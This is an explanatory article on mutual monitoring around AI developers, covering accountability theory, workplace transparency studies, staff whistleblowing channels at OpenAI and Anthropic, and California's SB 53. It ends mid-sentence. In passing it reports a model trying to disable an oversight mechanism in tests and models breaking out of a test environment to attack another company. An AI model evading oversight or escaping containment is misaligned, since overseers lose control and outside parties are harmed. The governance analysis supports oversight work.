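# Mutual monitoring among AI developers, their staff and their users

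## Who watches whom around an AI developer

Mutual monitoring around an AI developer means that the company, its staff, its users, its competitors and interested outsiders watch one another's conduct. A developer here is a company, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) or Google DeepMind, that trains advanced general-purpose AI models. For example, an employee might report to her managers that a team skipped a safety test, or a security team might search staff messages for the source of a leak. The company might scan a user's chat for signs that he plans to hurt someone, and a user might report a fault in the model. A volunteer with no tie to the company might compare a promise it made last year with the model it released this week.

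The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, published in September 2026, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They objected to how the company ran the tests; it had not skipped any. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team feeds the text of a leaked story into a customised ChatGPT that can read internal documents, email and Slack messages. The system then finds the files or channels that contain the leaked facts and lists who had access to them. That account rests on one unnamed person who spoke to another outlet, The Information, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. Independent security researchers report faults too, as well as ordinary users. Researchers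 told The New York Times that they had found bugs exposing OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded them. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took immediate action.

The parties differ a good deal in what they can see.

| Watcher | Whom or what it watches | What it can see that the others cannot | What stays out of its sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its staff, its users, its own models | Staff messages and access records; conversations across all its users; full test results | What staff say on private devices; faults that nobody reports |
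| Staff | Colleagues, managers, unreleased models | How a test really ran; what managers replied to a warning; how a model behaves before release | What the security team collects about them |
| Users | The released model | What happened in their own conversations, and what came of it afterwards | Other people's conversations; who reads theirs |
| Rival developers | Each other's models and claims | How a competitor's model does on tests they built for their own unreleased ones | The competitor's internal decisions |
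| Volunteers | Public promises and documents | Nothing secret, but several companies' public records side by side over years | Whatever the companies leave unpublished |

The top two rows overlap, because a company sees only through the people who work for it, but they differ in who may use the information and for what. People interviewed for NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* said that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. Such broad access is also the company's best reason for watching its staff, and a real one, since US prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Outsiders have no comparable access. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources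 to describe employees' fears, but readers cannot try the unreleased models to check whether those fears are justified.

### Where the ideas come from

Social scientists had terms for most of this before any of these companies existed. The media scholar Mark Andrejevic named the watching of one's equals "lateral surveillance" in *The Work of Watching One Another* (2005). Hacking with Care's blog post *On Lateral Surveillance (when hell is other people)* (2015) reproduces his definition, which covers spouses, friends and relatives who check up on each other with their own tools, and excludes employers who monitor employees and states that monitor citizens. His examples range from googling a new acquaintance to buying keystroke-monitoring software or a portable lie detector.

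Andrejevic argues that people in a climate of perceived risk borrow the methods of marketing and law enforcement to monitor those close to them. They do so partly because of an ideology that makes each person responsible for managing their own risks. He concludes that this peer monitoring copies and amplifies surveillance from above rather than weakening it, so that "all are simultaneously urged to become spies".

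Andrejevic draws on representative examples from dating, family life and consumer gadgets, so his work can identify a possible danger inside an AI company but can't show how large it is. The danger is that colleagues who watch each other for signs of leaking do management's monitoring for it. Colleagues who notice a skipped test are also monitoring their peers, but whether this strengthens management or checks it depends on where their report goes and who can act on it. Two companies that test each other's models fall outside Andrejevic's definition, which covers only individuals. Lateral monitoring is the wider term for watching among parties of similar standing, whether colleagues or rival companies.

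Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) describe sousveillance, or watching from below, as the inverse of surveillance, in which organisations observe people. In *Sousveillance*, they built the word from the French *sous* (below) and *veiller* (to watch). Their best-known example is the videotape that George Holliday, a Los Angeles resident, made of police officers beating Rodney King. The uproar led to a trial of the officers.

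In 2001 Mann and his students also tried this out in five public performances in the shopping district of a large Canadian city. They carried visible and hidden cameras into shops and malls, and sometimes projected the pictures for everyone to see. Ordinary people often put up with being filmed by other ordinary people. Staff responsible for a shop's own surveillance generally did not, and they objected most in places with the most cameras, such as casinos and jewellers. The performers could not find anyone who would take responsibility for the shops' cameras. Some managers pretended to be clerks and told the performers to get the manager's permission. Management said that head office had ordered the cameras, and head offices said that insurers required them. This was street theatre in one city, with no control group, and Mann and colleagues wondered whether Canadians defer to authority more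 than Americans do. But people who complain to large companies often see responsibility passed up the line in the same way.

The same work supplies the idea of asymmetric surveillance, in which the people watched cannot watch back or obtain comparable information about the watcher. A customs officer, for example, may search a traveller's pockets, but the traveller may not search the officer's. An AI company's security staff can be in the officer's position. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking to unlock their personal phones, a week before the company fired them. Opacity is a separate defect, in which the people watched do not know that the surveillance exists, what rules it follows, or what it has found. A company could remove the opacity by publishing exact rules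 for searching staff messages, but the search would remain just as one-sided.

### What accountability adds to watching

Holliday's tape mattered because there was a court that could try the officers. The shop performances had no such body behind them. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gives a definition that captures the difference. Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he gave it a narrow meaning. A relationship counts as accountability when:

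1. there is an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, which may be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office;
2. the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to that forum;
3. the forum can ask questions and pass judgement;
4. the actor may face consequences.

Each of these demands is fairly modest on its own. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but an actor that is free to give any account it likes, to nobody in particular, does not qualify. The consequences can be a fine, a prosecution, a blocked decision or a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who finds waste usually cannot punish anyone and leaves that to a parliament that can pressure the minister.

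Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating, perhaps followed by a judgement, are enough. Bovens sides with those who include consequences, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever uses, separates being held to account from volunteering information. That distinction seems right for AI companies, which volunteer a lot of information about themselves.

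Every part of the definition is present when an employee reports a skipped test to a board committee that can call in the head of testing, ask why the team left the test out, find the reasons poor and hold back the release. If her report instead goes to an inbox that nobody has to answer, the company learns something about its tests and about her, but she learns nothing about the company.

All this requires transparency, meaning information that outsiders can use to check what a developer does. Transparency alone is not accountability, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone to read it, ask about it or act on it. Bovens also distinguishes consultation from accountability. A company that asks the public how its next model should behave is seeking advice on future choices, whereas accountability concerns past conduct.

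He wrote about European public authorities, but researchers on algorithmic systems have repeatedly extended his definition to private technology companies. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues use his actor and forum in *Accountability Capture* (2025), but point out that a forum needs records, so an organisation that wants to be answerable has to rearrange its work to produce them. Those records often contain information about the people who use the system or are subject to it. In their survey of 100 practitioners, they found evidence of employees resisting the record-keeping. An arrangement meant to make a company answer to a regulator can therefore leave its staff more closely watched than before. Anyone who sets one up should expect some increase in staff monitoring and decide early whose activities the records will cover.

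### Why outsiders depend on the developer's own account

The matter is acute with AI because the party under scrutiny supplies most of the evidence. As Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out, developers themselves deliberately disclose most of the information that anyone shares about their practices, whether by choice, by industry custom or because a law requires it. (Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the study after he vetoed a state bill on AI safety.)

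Much of this information comes from two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published with the model. Cards can contain unflattering results. In its card for o1, OpenAI disclosed that the model tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of tests in which it had reason to believe that someone was monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing its goal. But company staff write these documents, and the company decides what goes in. David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He has since resigned and publicly argued that the company does not take enough care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial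 and error is over'*.

Staff like him are the main source of information that a company did not choose to release. An internal channel is a company's own route for staff to report concerns, often with an anonymous option. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based only on public facts.

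Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what developers do to reduce them, and 15% for the effects of models once people are using them. The scores are two years old and don't show how open any one company is today. They are also based on reports that the developers themselves submitted.

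Companies in other industries have abused the same position. Bommasani and colleagues recall that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative, and that it took litigation to reveal what tobacco companies knew about smoking. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers are themselves unsure about many of the risks, and some talk about them loudly. Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold information, since disclosure can expose a security weakness, a trade secret or somebody's personal data. Bommasani and colleagues accept these trade-offs but think the industry is far from the point where they would limit disclosure, so companies could reveal much more with little harm.

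Independent testing would reduce this dependence. Thousands of outsiders are willing to do it, their backgrounds are more varied than those of any company's staff, and they have no contract to protect. They can also find things the developer does not know. But many companies' terms of service prohibit such research, so a tester risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith under stated rules.

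The public tends to learn late about what happens inside an AI developer. The two OpenAI employees sent their emails months before the company's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, but the public read about the emails only after the attack.

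## Deciding whether a monitoring arrangement makes anyone answerable

A developer can have a reporting inbox, a written safety policy and a log of every test without having to explain itself to anyone. Six questions help to tell whether a monitoring arrangement makes anyone answerable. They were devised for this reference, and nobody has yet tried them on a sample of companies. They build on Bovens's definition of accountability, in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences, and on research into the limits of transparency. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) gives ten reasons why people who can look inside a system may still be unable to govern it. The paper is about algorithms, but most of the reasons also apply to companies.

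Take one watcher and one watched party at a time, because the answers depend on who is watching whom.

1. Does the watcher see the conduct that matters? Yes, if the watcher can see what people actually did, early enough to change the outcome, and knows enough to interpret it.
2. Do the watched know the rules? Yes, if they could say in advance what the watcher collects, who may look at it and what for.
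3. Can the watcher report without punishment? Yes, if someone who reports in good faith and turns out to be wrong keeps their job, pay and standing. Past cases are better proof of this than a policy.
4. Does the report reach someone independent? Yes, if the recipient did not make the decision in question and does not rely for pay or promotion on whoever did.
5. Must that person answer or act? Yes, if the recipient owes a reasoned reply by a fixed date and can either change something or pass the matter to someone who can.
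6. Can the watched inspect the watcher in turn? Yes, if they can find out, at least afterwards, who looked at what and why, and can complain to someone about misuse.

### Where people say yes too easily

A watcher may not see enough even when the company hands over documents. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records about a system, such as risk assessments and training manuals, from the logs the system produces as it runs. A manual only describes what should happen, so the watcher needs logs or a witness to find out what did. Too many records can also make the important ones hard to find. Ananny and Crawford give the example of an organisation that has to share its records and prints them all, so anyone looking for the incriminating page must search hundreds of reams of paper. Even complete access may not be enough. Ananny and Crawford also recall that engineers who had built image-recognition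 systems, and could see every part of them, could not say exactly why the systems mislabelled people with dark skin.

The duty to answer is easy to overestimate too. Many arrangements end once the company has explained its conduct. Publishing the explanation might embarrass the company into changing, but Ananny and Crawford point out that shame only works on those whom exposure can hurt. They cite data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, as an industry that has so far withstood calls for transparency. If bad conduct continues after the public learns of it, people may become more cynical. According to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, consequences can also be positive. Giving a team credit for disclosing a failed test holds it to account just as much as reprimanding it for hiding one.

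The ability to watch back matters most when a company watches its staff or users. When staff watch the company, it can nearly always watch them back because it owns the email system, and the danger is that it will use this power to find out who complained. An anonymous channel deliberately removes some of that power. Managers still need enough detail about the allegation to answer it, but they can usually get that without the complainant's name.

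The six answers should not be added into a score, because an arrangement makes somebody answerable only if it provides all four of sight, safety, independence and a duty to respond. A watcher who sees nothing has nothing to report, and a perfectly safe report achieves nothing if the recipient can ignore it. An arrangement can still make people answerable if they do not know the rules and cannot watch the watcher in return. For example, a company might search staff messages in secret and bring what it finds before an impartial panel with the power to dismiss people. That makes the staff answerable to the company, but it does not make the company answerable for its safety practices.

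### A worked example

Suppose that an invented developer has promised to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before any staff use it. A manager skips the test. Twenty employees work close enough to notice, and each has a 30% chance of doing so. Of those who notice, 2% would report it. Each employee then has a 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 chance of both seeing and reporting the breach. The chance of at least one report is one minus the chance that all twenty stay silent:

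1 − (1 − 0.006)^20 ≈ 11%

If 20% of those who notice would report it, each employee's chance of reporting rises to 0.06 and the chance of at least one report to about 71%. A report is only useful if the recipient acts on it, so the last column below gives the chance of at least one report multiplied by an assumed 50% chance that the recipient acts.

| Assumption | At least one report | A report that leads to action |
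|---|---|---|
| 30% see the breach, 2% of them report | 11% | 6% |
| Everyone sees the breach, 2% report | 33% | 17% |
| 30% see the breach, 20% of them report | 71% | 35% |

In this example, letting everyone see the breach in the test records helps much less than making people willing to report it, because visibility can rise only from 30% to 100%, while willingness starts at 2% and has far more room to grow. The result depends on these starting figures, which are made up. At a company where almost everyone would speak up but only one person in a hundred ever sees a test log, opening up the records would help more. Someone judging a real arrangement will rarely know either figure, but can often tell which is lower.

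The formula also assumes that the twenty people notice and decide independently, and in an office they usually don't. There might instead be a 30% chance that the manager announces the decision at a meeting all twenty attend, and a 70% chance that the manager tells nobody. If each person who knows still has a 20% chance of reporting, the chance of a report falls from 71% to about 30%, because 70% of the time nobody knows about the breach.

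Colleagues also wait for one another. An engineer who notices the missing test may think that someone closer to the testing team will raise it. When nobody does, she may take their silence as a sign that the manager had permission. Suppose that each employee would report with a probability of 20% if she were the only witness, but divides this by the number of witnesses she expects. With twenty employees, each with a 30% chance of noticing the problem, she expects six witnesses, so her probability of reporting drops to about 3.3%. The chance of at least one report is then only 18%. With forty employees it is still 18%, because each expects twice as many witnesses. It would be 92% if every witness among the forty reported with a probability of 20%, however many others she expected.

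The sign of this failure is that, after an incident, many people turn out to have known about the problem and none had reported it. A developer can make people less likely to wait for each other by giving one named person responsibility for confirming that each test took place, or by asking each of the twenty individually, since someone who is asked directly can't leave the answer to a colleague.

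### Why a colleague would report at all

The calculation takes the willingness to report as given, but economists have studied where it comes from, starting with a problem in profit sharing. If twenty people share a firm's profits equally, each keeps only a twentieth of what her extra effort earns, so she has little reason to work harder and can live off the others' efforts. Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, analysed how peer pressure could make up for this. In their account, profit sharing works together with shame, guilt, norms, empathy and mutual monitoring. Colleagues who lose money when someone slacks have a motive to watch her and pressure her.

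Laboratory tests have given this theory some support. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassent built a virtual workplace in which people slacked when they shared the proceeds. Very weak monitoring, anonymous and without face-to-face contact, was enough to counter the slacking.

*Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting* (Carpenter, Robbett and Akbar, 2016) is closer to the case of an employee who reports a colleague. In its experiment, 264 students worked in firms of one manager and three workers for ten rounds. Each round, workers chose an effort level from 1 to 8. Each unit of effort cost the worker 5 experimental dollars and earned the firm 25. The manager could fine workers but got only an unreliable signal of who had worked. Workers saw exactly how much effort each colleague had made, but couldn't identify the same colleague from one round to the next. Some firms shared profits, some let workers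 report each other to the manager, some did both and some did neither.

Peer reporting alone did not keep effort up. Effort was highest in firms that had both reporting and profit sharing, where workers were more willing to report shirkers and did so accurately. This is what Carpenter and colleagues had predicted. In their model, the satisfaction that a worker gets from reporting a colleague is proportional to

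λ × s × q × (ē − e)

where λ is how strongly she wants to repay others in kind, s is her share of the proceeds, q is what a unit of effort produces, and ē − e is how far the colleague's effort e falls short of the norm ē. If her share is zero, the whole product is zero and she has no reason to bother. The experiment also showed what false reports can cost, since a wrongful fine could strongly discourage people who had been working hard.

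The financial interest that made the students report shirkers could make employees of AI developers, many of whom own shares, press each other to keep quiet about skipped safety tests. Skipping a test, unlike slacking, may bring the model out sooner and make everyone's shares more valuable, at least until something goes wrong. Bonuses for a clean safety record would not solve this, because they reward hiding a breach as well as preventing one. The students also risked little by reporting a stranger in a game, whereas a researcher has to go on working with the person she reported. The experiments support giving colleagues a stake in the conduct they watch, but owning shares is probably the wrong stake where safety is concerned.

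### What people do when someone is watching

The chance of seeing a breach also depends on whether people know they are being watched, because they change what they do when they know. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied this at what was then the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, in southern China. The floor was open from end to end, hats were coloured by rank, and whiteboards displayed each line's hourly output. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers for a month, and only three senior managers knew who they were.

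The other workers taught the students quicker ways of doing each task, but told them to stop using these whenever a manager came near. One worker wrote 240 units on the whiteboard every hour, apparently without looking at the count. Workers said the suggestion boxes stayed empty because management would want data they did not have, or would blame any problem on their departure from the official method. The coloured hats were supposed to help workers find expertise, but they also made it easy to see a manager coming.

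Bernstein had planned to make the lines more visible in the experiment that followed, but a worker remarked that her line could be much more productive behind curtains, so he tried that instead. He chose two lines at random, each with a day shift and a night shift, which gave four curtained groups to compare with 28 uncurtained ones. Over the next five months, the curtained groups averaged 240 defect-free units an hour, up 11% from 216, while the others stayed at about 218. Statistical models that allow for differences between individual lines give a smaller gain, of roughly 15 to 17 units.

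People sometimes work harder just because they know they are in a study. To guard against this, Bernstein relied on the night shift, who thought the curtains were for the day shift. Their output rose even more, from 212 to 247. Workers attributed the gain to fixing small problems on the spot, trying out ideas before having to defend them, and spending less time on visitors and on pretending.

The result comes from two curtained lines in one factory. Bernstein could not take the curtains down to see whether output would fall, because the busy season had begun. He also tested privacy for a group rather than for individuals, since workers behind the curtain could see each other's tricks more openly than before.

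Bernstein's finding that watched employees hide what they do is the one most likely to apply to research staff. Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014) summarises his wider findings that employees who feel exposed conceal whatever departs from the norm, and sometimes stop experimenting altogether. Research consists largely of such departures, including half-formed doubts about a model and tests that lead nowhere. If the security team may read every message, a prudent researcher will put fewer doubts in writing, and a later investigator will have less evidence of who was worried and when.

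The gain in output is much harder to carry over to safety testing. The curtain hid only how people worked, while computers still counted every device and recorded every defect. Some circuit-board inspectors, for example, wanted to teach a student to check two boards at a time, and any faults this let through could have shown up in the quality figures. Safety testing has no such count. A team that makes half the effort to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model may report that it found none, and the mistake may come to light only after release, if at all. A watcher therefore needs to see how the team ran the test. A sensible division would keep early discussion and drafts private to the team, and open the test logs, settings and final results to whoever has to judge them.

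The factory also shows how much people being monitored should be able to see of their monitors. Workers there who could see a manager approaching had time to put on a performance. *Making Transparency Transparent*, Bernstein's later review of management research, found that managers think about observation almost entirely from the observer's side. A testing team should know that inspections happen, what they cover and, afterwards, who looked at its records, but it does not need to know when the next one will be.

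## Running an internal channel for staff to report safety concerns

An engineer who notices that her team has skipped a promised safety test needs to know where to report it and what the recipient will do with her report. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first large developer to publish its policy on such reports. According to The Information, it had got into trouble that May for making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares. The original policy is three pages long (OpenAI, 2024), and the January 2026 revision is 13 (OpenAI, 2026). Between the two versions, Anthropic published a narrower policy for reports of violations of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

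### Choosing a route

The engineer can post in a forum that the whole team reads, tell her manager or use the anonymous line. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first, because judging them takes a lot of context. That is sensible for most concerns, since the people who ran the test can often explain within the hour why they left something out. An open post also lets the other witnesses see that someone has noticed, so they stop waiting for each other to speak up. But it reveals her name, warns whoever skipped the test before anyone has secured the logs, and doesn't oblige anyone to answer.

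A manager who hears a safety concern can have a test run the same day. OpenAI expects its managers to pass concerns on promptly, but this is unreliable when the concern is about the manager's own decision. One remedy is to have managers log every safety concern with the channel, even those they settle on the spot. Otherwise the company can't tell if a manager keeps talking staff out of their concerns.

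An anonymous line hides a reporter's name, but the details in her report can still identify her. OpenAI states that it has no access to the metadata of reports on its Integrity Line, and that it can exchange messages with a reporter without learning who she is. But suppose twenty people knew about the test she reported. A manager who guesses at random has a 1 in 20 chance of naming her, and if the report mentions a result that only three of them had seen, the chance rises to 1 in 3. The recipient can help protect her by rewriting the allegation before showing it to anyone involved, and by requesting the logs of several tests rather than one. In 2024 OpenAI also forbade staff to try to identify anyone who reported anonymously through the line. Such a ban is worth having and has no drawbacks, but the confidentiality section of OpenAI's 2026 policy no longer contains it.

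A reporting line can't help staff who have never heard of it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, interviewed current and former insiders. Its *AI Companies* reports that a large share did not know or understand their company's system. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one insider felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically heard when someone took a training course on internal whistleblowing. These accounts show that such fears exist but not how common they are. Companies can easily fix the training problem by requiring everyone to take the course, so that attendance doesn't suggest that someone has a concern.

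### Whose concerns count, and which ones

Developers often hire contractors to attack their models to find faults and to run safety evaluations, so a contractor may notice a skipped test before any employee does. Limiting the channel to employees keeps the system simpler and leaves contractors to use their own employer's procedures, but it excludes some of the people best placed to notice problems. OpenAI's policy covers contractors, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI asks outside workers to go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

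Letting contractors report concerns is easier than protecting them, because a company can get rid of a contractor by not renewing her contract. Whoever runs the channel should record when each known reporter's contract ends and ask for written reasons if it isn't renewed.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, surveyed companies about their whistleblowing rules. In its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI listed current employees and contractors as protected from retaliation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also listed former employees, suppliers, academic partners and people who help the person reporting. xAI's policy covered only violations of the law, while the other three also covered breaches of the safety framework and credible dangers that break no rule. The wider scope is better for AI because a model can be dangerous even if no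 one has broken the law.

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy is deliberately narrow. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says that Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under policies it had not yet published. A dedicated channel takes a report straight to someone who knows the company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). But Anthropic revises that framework, which reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and changing the rules also changes what counts as a breach, so an engineer who thinks a new version has dropped an important safeguard has no breach to report.

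OpenAI sorts reports into two kinds. Misconduct is behavior that violates a law, a regulation or an OpenAI policy, or that endangers people at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm someone. The table compares how OpenAI treats each kind with the minimum that the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires of large developers.

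| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as an aim | No deadline | No deadline |
| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring special circumstances | Word when the review has ended | An update every month |
| Method | An investigator gathers documents and interviews people | Compliance staff review it with experts; OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation | Left to the company |
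| Who hears of it at the top | Possibly the board's audit committee | Possibly senior leaders or the board's safety committee | Officers and directors, at least every quarter |
| Check for retaliation afterwards | Possible after 30 to 45 days, for certain kinds of case | None stated | None stated |

In a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that the revised policy at least partly met eight of the 13 recommendations it had sent OpenAI on the old one, including three of the five it called critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already been working on the revision. AIWI counts the new deadlines among the three critical improvements, but they appear only in the part of the policy on misconduct, so someone who reports a safety concern still has no date by which to expect an answer.

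The skipped test could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as a safety concern, but it lists an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. The engineer will rarely know before an investigation whether her colleagues meant to break the rule. SB 53 obliges large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so skipping a test that the framework promises may be illegal, and OpenAI treats anything illegal as misconduct. She would do well to mention this in her report. A company writing its own policy can avoid the problem by setting the same deadline for every report before classifying it.

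### Who receives the report

A legal department can tell quickly whether a skipped test breaks the law, but its lawyers work for the company. AIWI cites a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no obligation to tell the government about a complaint. The company might also claim legal privilege over what its lawyers said about a report, which could keep those statements out of court if the reporter later sued for retaliation. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's first policy for sending reports to the same team that would have to defend the company.

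In the revision, OpenAI made its Compliance team responsible for the Integrity Line and for tracking each concern. A separate team can be more impartial and can notice when several reports point to the same manager. How separate it is depends on who appoints and can dismiss its head and who sets its budget, but AIWI found none of this in the policy. Legal is still one of the four teams that handle possible violations, according to OpenAI's announcement of the revision (OpenAI, 2026).

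Companies' own descriptions don't establish how independent their investigators are. When the Future of Life Institute asked, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all picked the strongest answer available, which was that their whistleblowing function could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI gave that answer in 2025, while its three-page policy was in force, but neither that policy nor the longer one guarantees this.

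The next choice is whether reports go to an executive or to the board. At Anthropic, reports go through an outside company's reporting tool to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI described the policy in December 2025. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president instead. AIWI's description mentions no separate investigator. An officer who knows the framework can understand a report at once and get the test rerun. But he is also responsible for making sure the company follows the framework, so every report he upholds reflects badly on his own work. Sending reports about him to the president addresses personal wrongdoing but not this everyday conflict, and the president is also an executive.

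Directors from outside the company have less to lose by upholding a report, and they can demand an explanation from the executives. But they meet infrequently, may not understand the test and get most of their facts from the staff they are supposed to check. A reasonable compromise is for the officer to receive and answer the report while one outside director gets a copy at the same time, so the officer can act quickly but can't suppress it. At OpenAI, the Compliance team decides whether a safety concern goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and the policy gives the reporter no way to take it to the committee directly.

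### From acknowledgement to appeal

Acknowledging a report records when the company learned of the problem and reassures the reporter that someone has read her message. The later deadlines are harder to set. If they are too short, investigators close cases before they understand them, but an update after 30 days comes too late if the model will be released in ten. The recipient should therefore ask every reporter what will happen if nobody acts, and how soon, and should be able to hold the release or take the matter straight to someone who can.

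In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google DeepMind described the most generous deadlines: an acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90. If it missed them, staff could go higher in the company or to a regulator. But the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public policy at Google DeepMind, only a code of conduct with some of the reporting channels, so outsiders can't check those promises against a published policy.

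To investigate misconduct, OpenAI first checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and determines whether a violation occurred. The investigator then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". Managers need a say in the discipline because they usually have to carry it out. A better policy would keep them from influencing the finding by having the investigator record it before management sees it.

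For an AI safety concern, compliance instead examines whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. It can close the case if it concludes that they have. A good argument for this is that compliance staff can't judge whether a biology test was thorough enough, researchers disagree about such things all the time, and a channel that reopened every lost argument would soon be useless.

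But the right people can have all the information and still make a dangerous decision, perhaps because they are under pressure to release. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring during tests wrote to executives who had the authority to decide. A review of this kind could have found that the concern had reached the right people and gone no further. When a concern involves severe harm, someone outside the chain of decision should also examine its substance and write down why the company is going ahead.

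Once a case is closed, the reporter's main worry is what will happen to her. OpenAI counts isolating someone and reducing her responsibilities as retaliation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which a resentful manager could most easily use to disguise it. In some types of cases, such as harassment, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to see how she is doing. That can catch a sudden demotion but is too early to catch a bad review or a missed promotion. Another check after the next pay round, comparing her rating with earlier ones, would catch more.

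AIWI found no appeal process in OpenAI's policy. An appeal gives the reporter a second hearing if the first one missed evidence, but it also prolongs the matter for people who may have done nothing wrong. Allowing only one appeal, and only for ignored evidence or a conflict of interest, would limit the delay. Someone who had no part in the first decision, such as an outside director, needs to hear the appeal.

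### What California requires

SB 53 requires an internal reporting channel at companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must provide a reasonable process through which a "covered employee" can report anonymously if she believes in good faith that the company has violated the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

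Every month, the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. Officers and directors have the power to act on the concerns, but this requirement doesn't oblige them to, and they may not see a report for three months if it arrives just after a quarterly round.

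SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves companies a lot of room for interpretation. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this could include everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. Contractors are excluded, unless a court decides that a long-term, full-time contractor is really an employee. A narrow reading also weakens anonymity, because it is easier to guess who made a report when fewer people can use the channel. SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify that person.

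The law also doesn't define a reasonable process, so a company could put the channel under its legal team or under an executive whom staff might want to report. The Institute also found that staff can use the channel if they act in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the report is true. An engineer with an honest hunch and little evidence could use the channel properly and have no claim under that section if her manager identified and punished her.

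OpenAI's policy does not include the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors, though AIWI notes that OpenAI may provide them in practice. A company should put both in its policy, because staff can't insist on a duty they don't know about.

### Whether reporting inside works

The best evidence for internal channels comes from a 2020 study at George Washington University, which AIWI cites in its call for companies to publish their policies. The study analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Firms with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. If reports simply tracked wrongdoing, those firms would have had more of both. But this is only a correlation, and well-run firms may both encourage people to speak up and break fewer laws. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI safety,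 because a developer can take serious risks for years before anybody sues.

The evidence against internal channels concerns retaliation. AIWI cites research by Kohn and others which found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. AIWI's article on Anthropic gives a figure of 95% for cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. These figures do not by themselves show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally, because most people report internally first. About three quarters of those who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme in its 2021 report had first tried to raise their concerns internally.

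To see how much riskier internal reporting is, one has to compare the two shares. If *a* is the share of all reporters who go inside first and *r* is their share of retaliation cases, then their risk relative to everyone else's is

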